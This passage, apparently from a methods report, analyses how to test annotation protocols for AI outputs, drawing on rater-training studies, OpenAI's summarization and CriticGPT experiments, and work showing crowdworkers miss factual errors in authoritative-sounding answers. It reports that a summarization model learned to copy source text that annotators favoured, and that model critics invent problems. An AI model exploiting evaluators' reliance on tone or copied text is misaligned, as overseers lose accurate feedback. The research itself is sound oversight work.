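Several early studies also make it hard to tell which part of the training helps, because only the frame-of-reference group practised and received feedback. In some, its session was longer too. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated the effects of these parts. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. Teaching the common standard raised agreement but added nothing to accuracy. Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on annotation protocols, because a team that measured only agreement would have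 credited the wrong part of the training.

### Where true scores come from

True scores are arguably just another kind of agreement, among experts. For the counting task, Pulakos set a true score when at least eight of ten experts agreed on how often a manager did something. All ten agreed on 76% of the items, but they could still have made the same mistake.

The objection is weaker for counts of behaviour than for ratings of effectiveness. The experts had the scripts and time to study them, and anyone can replay a recording to check how often a manager interrupted, though not whether an interruption was good management. The true scores for effectiveness correlated at 0.94 on average with those from the counting task. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the two forms drew on the same examples of behaviour.

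*An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes* (Cotten, 2004) shows how readily people adopt a standard they are taught. In a pilot study, 130 students listed things that good and bad professors do. Cotten then taught other students that some of the bad behaviours were good, citing educational research that did not exist. The trained students' idea of a good professor shifted towards the one she had taught them, and it shifted more than that of untrained students.

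A company could do the same by accident. If its trainers and experts share a mistaken idea of good work, training will bring everyone else's ratings closer to the experts' and appear to improve accuracy. Comparing the ratings with a measure that does not depend on those experts, such as sales or later promotions, might expose the problem, though such measures also have flaws.

*Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) describes the ultimate goal of frame-of-reference training as getting people to share and use common ideas of performance. An employer is entitled to decide what it values, and annotators who apply its standard consistently may be doing exactly what it wants. Comparing their ratings with expert scores can show whether they follow the standard, but not whether the standard identifies the people who do the job best.

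### Essays and first impressions

Many English teachers objected to writing tests that involved no writing, but when students wrote essays, different people often gave the same essay different marks. Holistic scoring offered a solution. Haswell and Elliot define it as a method in which each annotator gives the whole essay a single mark on a common scale, and the final score comes from two or more independent marks. Annotators read quickly and practise together beforehand.

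In 1984, Davida Charney argued that the training may produce agreement by directing readers to superficial features. In the earlier model of a shared cue, the training might increase s, the share of items that people judge by the cue, without improving p, their accuracy when they judge the content. Gardiner (2004) describes a related objection in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, that hasty readers may let their first impression decide the mark.

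Essay length may be one such cue. On the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, holistic marks correlated strongly with separate marks for individual features of the writing, largely because length affected both. This fits Charney's argument but doesn't prove it, because longer essays may be better if they develop their ideas more fully, and untrained people might rely on length just as much. A direct test would be to give trained and untrained annotators versions of the same essay with different handwriting, spelling or padding, much as Latham and colleagues showed managers the same applicant after different candidates.

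Supporters of holistic scoring, such as Edward White, admitted that it was imperfect but argued that it had made direct tests of writing practical. That is a good argument against going back to multiple-choice tests. Machines can mark those with perfect consistency, so if agreement were all that mattered, there would be no reason to have students write. Haswell and Elliot also note that people in education find a judgement of the whole essay more useful than a count of its features.

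These are reasons schools might prefer holistic scoring to the alternatives, but they don't establish whether training makes annotators more superficial. Other researchers have asked annotators to think aloud as they mark, which could reveal whether they consider an essay's argument and organisation. However, people may not notice everything that influences them, and thinking aloud may slow them down.

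### What carries over to AI outputs

The experience with error training is a reason to be careful when warning annotators about a bias. Suppose the longer of two chatbot answers is better in 60% of pairs. If a team tells annotators not to favour length, and they then choose the longer answer exactly half the time, at least 10% of their labels must be wrong. Their choices would look more balanced, and they might agree more often if they all penalised the same long answers.

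Practice with feedback seems more promising, especially for judgements that someone can check. A trainer can show annotators an answer with a known factual error, let them assess it, then point out the error and explain how to find it. The team should test them on new answers, since they could pass a test on the old ones by remembering them.

An annotation team could also easily adapt the two-version test from the managers' workshop by showing some annotators an answer and others the same answer with a more confident tone or a redundant paragraph. If the ratings differ, the annotators are responding to the change in style. The test doesn't require a true score, but it can expose only the biases that the team thinks to test for.

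Other findings apply less well to annotation. Leniency can't affect a forced choice between two answers, since raising both scores leaves the preference unchanged. Halo can still affect it, if a pleasant tone makes an answer seem more factual. Managers often have to remember months of an employee's work, whereas annotators usually have the answers in front of them, much like the students in the laboratory studies, who rated recordings soon after watching them. But those students rated only a handful of performances, so the studies can't show how annotators will behave after rating thousands of answers.

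The doubt about true scores applies most to questions of taste. A team can check historical records if experts mark a date in a chatbot's answer as wrong. But if the experts prefer one answer's tone, a new protocol that brings annotators' ratings closer to theirs has taught the annotators to predict the experts' taste, which may differ from the users' taste.

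## Summaries and factual errors: annotators checked against researchers

In 2019, the AI company OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that annotators preferred. The annotators liked the results much more than the researchers did. The following year, OpenAI changed the annotation protocol, and annotators' choices came much closer to the researchers'. Both teams published how often annotators agreed with one another and how often they agreed with researchers, so we can see what we would have missed with only the first figure.

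### Annotators who preferred copied text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the first project. Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI read a news article or a Reddit post and chose the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on up to 60,000 of these choices, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

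The resulting model copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the original to a human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

Copying was a sensible cue for accuracy because copied sentences are usually true to the original, and annotators had instructions to penalise information that was not in it. The researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and found that 26 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But a good summary must also cover the important points, and someone who looks mainly for copied text can miss an omission. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators relied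 on this cue because it was quick to check.

Scale AI's quality checks were poorly suited to catching annotators' habit of favouring copied text. The company mixed items on which several trusted annotators had agreed into the freelancers' work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted annotators had the same habit, these checks would have removed freelancers who didn't.

Afterwards, two researchers labelled a sample of 100 items that five annotators had also labelled. They did this for Reddit summaries and for a task in which annotators chose the happiest of four continuations of a story. Random choices would match 25% of the time.

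| Who made the same choice? | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An annotator and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives 46% for agreement between annotators and researchers on summaries. Annotators agreed with one another more often about summaries than about happy continuations, so a team that measured only agreement among annotators would have trusted the summary labels more. Yet annotators matched the researchers less often on summaries (38%) than on happy continuations (44%). That difference could be noise, but a comparison within each task gives stronger evidence.

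If each item has one best answer, and everyone looks for it and makes independent mistakes, but researchers make fewer, then an annotator should agree with a researcher more often than with another annotator. Corrected for chance, agreement on summaries is (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.28 between annotators and (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.48 between researchers. If wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three options, the expected value for an annotator and a researcher is √(0.28 × 0.48) = 0.37, or about 52% before the correction. The actual rate was 38%, about two and a half standard errors lower.

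For happy continuations, the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the actual 44%. The annotators seem to have agreed with the researchers on what makes a continuation happy, but only partly on what makes a summary good.

### What OpenAI changed in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe a much more closely supervised protocol:

- Annotators compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence instead of choosing the best of four.
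- The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a small group of annotators, and then drafted detailed instructions.
- New annotators practised on a shared set of items. For some, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
- The researchers kept annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They later dismissed the lowest performers.
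- Before reading the original post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed if they already knew the story.
- The researchers collected labels in large batches, not continuously while the model trained, which left more time for checks.
- Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, and sometimes discussed disagreements with researchers by video call.

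The next table compares the results for summaries, with chance-corrected agreement in brackets. The middle column covers pairs of summaries from a single model, for which the team had the most researcher labels.

| Who made the same choice? | 2019, best of four | 2020, one model's summaries | 2020, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 46% (0.28) | not reported | 72% (0.44) |
| An annotator and a researcher | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
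| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) | not reported |

Raw agreement was bound to rise because annotators had two options instead of four. Once we correct for this, researchers agreed with one another about as often in both years, while agreement between annotators and researchers roughly tripled. If the 2020 comparisons had been easier, researchers should have agreed with one another more often too. The comparison is still rough, because the summaries came from different models and the 2020 figures exclude pairs on which either person had no preference.

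The new protocol as a whole probably brought annotators' judgments closer to the researchers'. But the team didn't test each change separately, so we can't tell how much of this came from teaching annotators the researchers' standard and how much from hiring people who already shared it, or whether writing down an interpretation first helped.

A second sign of improvement is that annotators stopped favouring text copied from Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copied summaries did poorly in their evaluations. But the team had also filtered the posts and removed very short and very long human-written summaries, so the copied text may have been compared with better summaries.

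It is less clear how much the new protocol improved the summaries written by OpenAI's models. Annotators preferred summaries from a model trained on the new labels to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from human-written examples. This shows that the new labels were useful, but not that they were more useful than labels from the old protocol. Along with the protocol, the team had changed the training method and switched to larger models. A fair test would be to train the same model on labels from each protocol.

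Taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This suggests that the annotators did not mostly share the same mistakes, because if they had, the vote would have helped much less. Removing the annotators who agreed least did not make reward models more accurate.

### Were the annotators wrong about copying?

On news articles, the 2020 annotators still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54. Length was part of the reason, but Stiennon and colleagues estimated that text copied from the article would still have scored 5.68 at the same length as the human-written summaries.

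The researchers then looked at 143 of these comparisons. In 20, the annotator had scored the copied text at least three points higher. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, probably because news sites write such highlights for people who have seen the headline. Ten contained information not in the article. The researchers read the annotators' explanations and thought they made sense.

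This casts some doubt on the 2019 diagnosis. Annotators may have preferred copied news sentences partly because the alternatives were bad, not only because copying was easy to check. However, the researchers read the annotators' explanations first, which may have made the annotators' choices more persuasive. They also concentrated on the pairs where annotators most strongly favoured the copied text. A fairer check would have given the researchers a random sample of pairs without the annotators' scores or explanations.

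### Factual errors in confident answers

Judging whether an answer contains a factual error is less a matter of opinion than judging whether a summary is good. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to explanations written by several language models. The researchers told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

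In the first experiment, five people labelled each of 200 pairs of answers. Agreement, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer, and the researchers considered these levels good. They also planted distractors, which were answers a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the distractor lower than the other answer over 97% of the time.

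Anyone who reads the question can spot a distractor, so passing this test doesn't show that someone checks facts. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in distractors, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. This resembles the halo effect that psychologists found in ratings of employees.

An AC1 of 0.64 is also compatible with a lot of disagreement. Let f be how often the average crowdworker reports a factual error. From the definition of AC1, two crowdworkers must disagree on a share 0.36 × (1 − 2f(1 − f)) of answers. That share can't exceed 2f, because every disagreement requires one of them to report an error, so f was at least 14%. Yet after the researchers combined the labels, mainly by majority vote, the rate was only 4% to 8%, depending on the source of the answers. Many reports of errors must have been discarded in this step. Some were probably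 mistaken, but others may have come from the only person who looked the fact up.

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to sound either cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritative and persuasive. Two other instructions were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions. The researchers labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

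| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in authoritative answers, but the researchers found twice as many errors in those answers as in cautious ones. Someone who used the crowdworkers' labels to choose between these two styles would have chosen the less accurate one. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they found at most about 9% of the errors in authoritative answers, compared with up to 57% in cautious answers.

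It is much easier to see whether annotators rely on an answer's tone when researchers control that tone. In ordinary data, confident answers might contain fewer errors because models sound more certain about subjects they handle well, so annotators who found fewer errors in confident answers could be right. The researchers used hidden instructions to choose which answers sounded confident, so the tone no longer depended on how well the model handled the subject.

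The instructions changed more than the tone, however. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the researchers needed their own labels. Those labels make it possible to compare the crowdworkers' shortfalls, which were about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for authoritative ones. A cleaner test would use the two-version design of the managers' workshop, keeping every claim the same and changing only the wording.

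The researchers' figures are also uncertain. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five rows, each row has about 60 answers, and the 95% interval for authoritative answers runs from about 14% to 36%. Even the low end is far above the crowdworkers' 2.2%. The evidence that tone widened the shortfall is weaker, at roughly two standard errors.

### Building a gold set

In all three studies, the researchers supplied the reference labels themselves. Ziegler and colleagues admitted they were "epistemically uneasy" about reporting such labels. Reference labels would be better if they came from experts who did not design the protocol and do not know which protocol or model produced each item.

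The experts should also label items before they see anyone else's answers. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or those of a language model. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), which reviews annotation in education, describes a project where two experts independently reviewed examples in random order without seeing the earlier labels. But they reviewed only examples where language models disagreed with the original label, so they could not find mistakes that the models and the original annotators shared. A gold set needs a random sample that includes items on which everyone agreed.

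Experts can still see an answer's tone when the labels are hidden. To keep it from influencing them, a team could have someone else rewrite the answer as a plain list of factual claims. The experts would then check each claim without seeing how confident the original wording was.

Experts will disagree, so they need to record their first labels before discussing them. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons in the main 2020 sample, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The 73% figure better reflects how much their judgements varied. Agreement may have been higher after discussion because they corrected each other's oversights or because the more persuasive person usually won.

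*Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, recommends that experts first label independently and then reconcile selected items, which saves expensive time. It also recommends that they write down the evidence for each label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found labels of evaluative language hard to evaluate because the researchers didn't know what the annotators had focused on. It concludes that the guidelines should have specified whether to label explicit evaluations, implicit ones or both. Written reasons would help a team tell this kind of confusion from carelessness.

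Besides the random sample, a gold set should contain items on which a surface cue points to the wrong answer. Stiennon and colleagues created some of these when they asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits. Other annotators preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, but only 76.4% of the time when the improvement made the summary shorter, which suggests that length influenced them. The team's larger reward model showed a much bigger drop, from 82.8% to 62.6%. Results on such items should be reported separately, since a set full of difficult cases will make annotators look less accurate than they are in ordinary work.

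Annotators shouldn't be able to recognise gold items, the ones used to check their work. Scale AI's gold items in 2019 came from the original language model. As training changed the model's style, the gold items began to look different from the other summaries, so a freelancer could in principle have made an effort only on those.

### How many gold items a team needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new protocol raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. It labels one set of items under the old protocol and a separate set under the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of items in each set is

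n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

With 300 items in each set, the team would detect the improvement only about 28% of the time. Many teams could therefore improve their labels and find no significant difference.

Using the same items for both protocols can reduce the number. What matters then is how often the new protocol corrects a wrong label, b, and how often it spoils a right one, c. The team needs roughly

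n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)².

If the new protocol corrects 10% of labels and spoils 5%, accuracy rises by five points, and the team needs only about 470 items. It needs fewer because items that are easy or hard under both protocols no longer add noise to the comparison. If success under one protocol were independent of success under the other, the new protocol would correct 22.5% of labels and spoil 17.5%, and the team would need about 1,250 items. That is still half as many gold labels as two separate sets require.

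Different people should work under each protocol, because someone who has already labelled an item may remember it. The team should recruit enough people and assign them to the protocols at random. Suppose annotators' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of five points, and five people use each protocol. Differences between these people alone give the comparison a standard error of √(2 × 5²/5) = 3.2 points, so a real five-point gain could easily go unnoticed, however many items they label.

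Mistakes in the gold labels further increase the number of items needed. If OpenAI's researchers made independent mistakes, their 73% agreement would mean that each was right about 84% of the time. Measured against labels of that quality, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would appear as a rise from 63.6% to 67%. Detecting that rise would take about 3,100 items per protocol if each protocol used a separate set. Careful adjudication may therefore be a better use of money than a larger set of items each labeled by one expert.

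### When a high accuracy score means little

Accuracy against a gold set can mislead in some of the same ways as agreement. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for a dataset that Amazon Web Services built to study how language models judge their own answers. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers on six qualities. A separate team of experts rated a random 210 of the answers three times each. The researchers counted an annotator's rating as accurate if it fell anywhere between the lowest and highest expert rating.

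| Quality | Accuracy against experts | Correlation with experts | All three annotators agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 87% | 0.47 | 67% | 0.47 |
| Conciseness | 95% | 0.12 | 88% | 0.15 |
| Logical robustness | 95% | 0.23 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Logical correctness | 92% | 0.37 | 90% | 0.31 |
| Helpfulness | 84% | 0.56 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness | 92% | 0.21 | 83% | 0.15 |

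Annotators were 95% accurate on conciseness, but their ratings barely correlated with the experts'. On helpfulness, they had the lowest accuracy and the highest correlation. The conciseness ratings were heavily skewed, so an annotator who gave nearly every answer the most common rating would have scored well without noticing which answers rambled. Any rating within the experts' range also counted as correct, which made high scores even easier to get, especially where the experts disagreed.

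Annotators passed more than 97% of the attention checks, but this doesn't show that they could spot factual errors. The checks contained answers to the wrong prompt, sentences with the words in reverse order, or text with many characters missing. Someone who wasn't reading could fail them, but an annotator who read an answer carefully and trusted a false claim could still pass.

A team should compare annotators' accuracy with the accuracy of giving the same answer every time. In Hosking and colleagues' second experiment, a person who never reported a factual error would have matched the researchers' labels on about 80% of the answers written without a hidden instruction. A team learns more from the share of real errors that annotators found and the share of reported errors that were real.

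Merging categories can raise accuracy as well as agreement. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a language model labelled how chatbots treated a disputed claim. On responses where the two experts agreed with each other, the model matched them 44.9% of the time with four categories and 85.2% after the researchers merged these into "keep" and "drop".

### Experts who share the bias

Experts can also rely on surface cues, and a cue they share with annotators will make the annotators look more accurate than they are. In the earlier example of a shared cue, annotators who followed it on half the pairs were right 67.5% of the time. If the experts followed the same cue on those pairs and were right on all the others, the annotators would appear 87.5% accurate.

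An authoritative tone may also have reassured Hosking and his colleagues. If so, they missed some errors in the confident answers, and the crowdworkers' true shortfall was larger than 22 points. The researchers may instead have searched harder for errors in those answers, which could have overstated the shortfall. They suspected that confident wording would mislead people, and they do not report labelling the answers without knowing which instruction had produced them. They describe their labels as a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased.

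Experts can reduce this problem by citing a source for every factual label, so that others can check it. A team can also vary the tone of the same claims and see whether the experts' labels change. Seeded errors reduce the dependence on expert judgement. Experts with different backgrounds may notice different mistakes. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, for instance, lists as a weakness that all its human annotators were non-native speakers of English, because the task was to recognise subtle evaluations in English text.

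For matters of taste, these precautions can make a reference more consistent without making it the right one. OpenAI defined a good summary as one that its own researchers would judge to be good, so agreement with them was a reasonable measure of success. Stiennon and colleagues warned against using researchers' labels as the reference for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. They recommended involving people from the groups the technology affects in defining good behaviour and labelling examples of it.

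## Bugs planted in computer code

Seeded errors make a team less dependent on expert labels. In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI used seeded errors to test whether comments from a language model help people find faults in text and code. The models are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful examples of how to test a protocol.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had annotators write two summaries of one aspect of a text, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. The writers also described the flaw. Other annotators then listed everything they thought was wrong with the summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the model's help.

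Annotators with help criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those without, but they might have accepted bad suggestions. A count of criticisms could not rule this out, so the writers who had planted flaws in the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism of those summaries was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from annotators without help and 71% from those with it. Because annotators with help made more criticisms, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

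### How contractors planted and reviewed the bugs

In the second experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) hired contractors from the pool of annotators who produced training data for ChatGPT. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. In one example, a function was supposed to make several separate empty lists, but the edited version made several references to a single list, so changing one would change them all.

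To keep the bugs from being too obvious, the researchers asked contractors to check that a language model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. Some started with a blank form, while others received one prefilled with comments from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise answers. Reviewers who received these comments often kept or deleted them, but less often rewrote them or added their own.

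Finally, contractors compared four reviews of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They read the description of the planted bug and rated each review on several points, including whether it mentioned the bug, missed any other severe problem, invented a problem or included a trivial complaint.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more planted bugs than people working alone. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They also invented more problems and made more trivial complaints than people working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about problems a model had invented.

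Contractors agreed more often about whether a review mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. When they compared reviews of ordinary low-rated code and had no bug description, they often disagreed about which review was better. They agreed considerably more when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description.

Agreement probably rose for a good reason here, since the description gave contractors a fact to check. The researchers also had evidence from outside the annotation process. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 scored that test. McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement had led to a worse reward model. But the planted bugs also gave the critics more errors to learn from, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.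 A description can also narrow a contractor's attention, so that a review that finds a different serious bug gets too little credit.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A team that plants errors can easily measure its annotators' hit rate, the share of items with a planted error that they flag. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean items that they flag, because an annotator who flags every item has a perfect hit rate. Two annotators who do this also agree on every item.

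Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory supposes that each item gives an annotator some impression of how wrong it is, and that the annotator flags it if the impression passes a threshold. Impressions vary from item to item, but are stronger on average for items with an error. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

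d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. A d′ of 0 means that annotators can't tell flawed items from clean ones.

Suppose annotators using protocol one flag 80% of planted errors and 10% of clean items. Their d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Annotators using protocol two flag 90% of planted errors and 40% of clean items, so their d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. The table also shows what would happen in a batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of them with an error, if annotators caught natural errors as often as planted ones.

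| | Protocol one | Protocol two |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Agreement between two annotators on items with a planted error | 68% | 82% |
| Errors caught in the batch | 80 | 90 |
| Sound answers flagged in the batch | 90 | 360 |
| Share of flagged answers that contain an error | 47% | 20% |

The agreement figures assume that annotators decide independently and find every planted error equally hard. Annotators are worse at telling good answers from bad ones under protocol two, and catch more errors only because they flag more of everything. If annotators using protocol one lowered their threshold until they too flagged 40% of clean items, they would catch about 97% of the errors. A team that looked only at items with planted errors would see annotators catch more errors and agree more often under protocol two, and would probably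 adopt it.

Protocol two catches ten more errors in the batch but raises 270 more false alarms. It could still be the better choice if the team could not change the threshold and a missed error did more than 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold under protocol one would be better still, and often takes only an instruction to flag anything doubtful.

Estimating d′ takes many items. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean items per protocol, the standard error of the difference between 2.1 and 1.5 is about 0.3, so even a gap this large would just miss the usual threshold for significance. If annotators catch every planted error or flag no clean items, the formula gives an infinite d′, and the team has to adjust the counts slightly or add harder items.

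No one can calculate d′ from the main results of McAleese and colleagues, because all the programs had a known bug. The researchers recorded how many reviews invented a problem, but not how often people found fault with sound code. Some of the benefit of CriticGPT's comments may therefore have come from a lower threshold for reporting a problem. People without help caught fewer bugs than the models, and the researchers thought this was mainly because those people made fewer comments. Telling people to write longer reviews might have had some of the same effect as CriticGPT's comments.

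There is also some evidence of better judgement. The researchers could make CriticGPT write longer or shorter reviews, and the longer ones caught more bugs but included more false or trivial complaints. When reviews were equally comprehensive, people working with CriticGPT made fewer such complaints than CriticGPT did alone.

Another experiment measured people's accuracy directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose, without running the code, between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed a set of tests. Critiques from a model did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version and couldn't find the bugs in such difficult code, so the result doesn't contradict the main findings. But annotators who produce preference data make the same kind of choice, and listing more faults isn't enough to improve it.

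*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses planted errors to test how people review AI output. The study compares interface features meant to make people think before they accept an AI's plan for a writing task, such as finding the main themes in reviews of an app. The researchers planted errors in the plans, including an incorrect step, and gave all participants the same plans and drafts so that differences in material could not explain differences between interfaces. They looked for both overreliance on the AI, which leads people to accept flawed plans (misses), and underreliance, which can lead them to reject sound ones (false alarms).

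### Are planted errors like natural ones?

McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on natural bugs, in programs that a contractor had rated low while pointing out a clear problem. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more severe on average. This is partly because someone had already caught every natural bug in the set, whereas contractors had designed the planted ones to get past a critic. Neither set included the natural bugs that everyone misses, which are the ones a team most needs to know about.

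CriticGPT's comments made people's reviews more comprehensive for both planted and natural bugs. But contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time for natural bugs. A team that tested only planted bugs would have correctly concluded that the model wrote better reviews than people, but overestimated its advantage.

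Planted bugs were less reliable for choosing between models. Before the researchers added a search step that produced longer reviews, CriticGPT missed substantially fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but its reviews of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, and the researchers found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among planted bugs. ChatGPT's larger training budget also helps to explain the result, since CriticGPT did better on both kinds of bug than a version of ChatGPT with a budget closer to its own.

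Annotators could specialise in the same way, especially if their pay or their job depends on catching planted errors. They may learn which types of error the team tends to plant, or notice traces of the editing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, used a language model to write contradictions and insert them into papers. When people checked 50 of these, they rated 34% as not following smoothly from the surrounding sentences and 8% as obviously written by AI. A reader could notice an awkward transition without understanding the argument.

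McAleese and colleagues looked for such traces by training models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious marks. Larger models did better, perhaps because they detected the bugs rather than traces of editing. For summaries, a team could run a simpler check by showing people altered and unaltered summaries without the original text and asking which were altered. If the planted errors are factual claims that can be checked only against the original, people should do no better than chance.

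Making errors harder to find can introduce another bias. Suppose annotators miss any given bug half the time by luck, and the team keeps only the bugs they missed. The next time the same annotators see those bugs, they will catch half of them, even if the protocol hasn't changed. To compare two protocols fairly, the team should choose its planted errors without using results from either.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

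A planted error can test only for a kind of flaw that someone thought of. All the bugs in OpenAI's evaluation were in short programs, and the researchers did not study complex bugs spread over many lines. People might get better at finding local mistakes without getting better at noticing that two distant parts of a program don't work together.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much the choice of errors can matter. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If he had only inserted mistakes, the systems together would have caught every error. Human reviewers may miss different errors, but they too could find it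 harder to notice something missing than something wrong. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell from the scores which system was best at distinguishing errors from sound passages.

A team can make its planted errors more representative by first asking experts to find natural errors in a random sample, then planting the same types in similar proportions. It should report results separately for each type, because an average could hide that a protocol helps with wrong dates but not with missing warnings. If a new protocol helps annotators catch many more planted errors but no more of the natural ones that the experts found, the planted errors are probably a poor imitation.

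Despite these limits, planted errors have a practical advantage over a random sample when natural errors are rare. If 5% of answers contain a serious error, experts have to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 of them. A team can plant 100 with much less work.

Clean items can be harder to obtain than flawed ones. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. Some of the extra low ratings may have been mistakes, and the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem were probably worse to begin with. Still, a single top rating does not guarantee that an answer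 is clean.

Hidden errors in supposedly clean items make good annotators look worse than they are. If 10% of the clean items in the earlier example contained a real error, annotators using protocol one would flag 80% of those items, and the team would count these correct flags as false alarms. The measured false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 17%, and d′ would fall from 2.1 to 1.8. The team can have annotators mark where the error is, so that experts can check whether each apparent false alarm points to a real error. This also stops an annotator from getting credit for flagging a flawed answer for the wrong reason.

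When annotators see comments from a model, the team also needs to know how often they accept bad ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that model critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent biases, which could make the labels worse for training. A team can test whether annotators accept bad comments by attaching false ones to correct answers, as translation researchers have done with false error marks in correct translations.

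## Error marks supplied in advance in translation evaluation

Researchers who compare translation systems have tried giving annotators a computer-generated list of likely errors before the annotators start work. In one such experiment, agreement between annotators rose sharply. The researchers had also planted errors in some translations. Annotators with the list marked more of the planted errors than those without it, but they were less likely to score the damaged translation lower than the original.

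### Two ways to judge a translation

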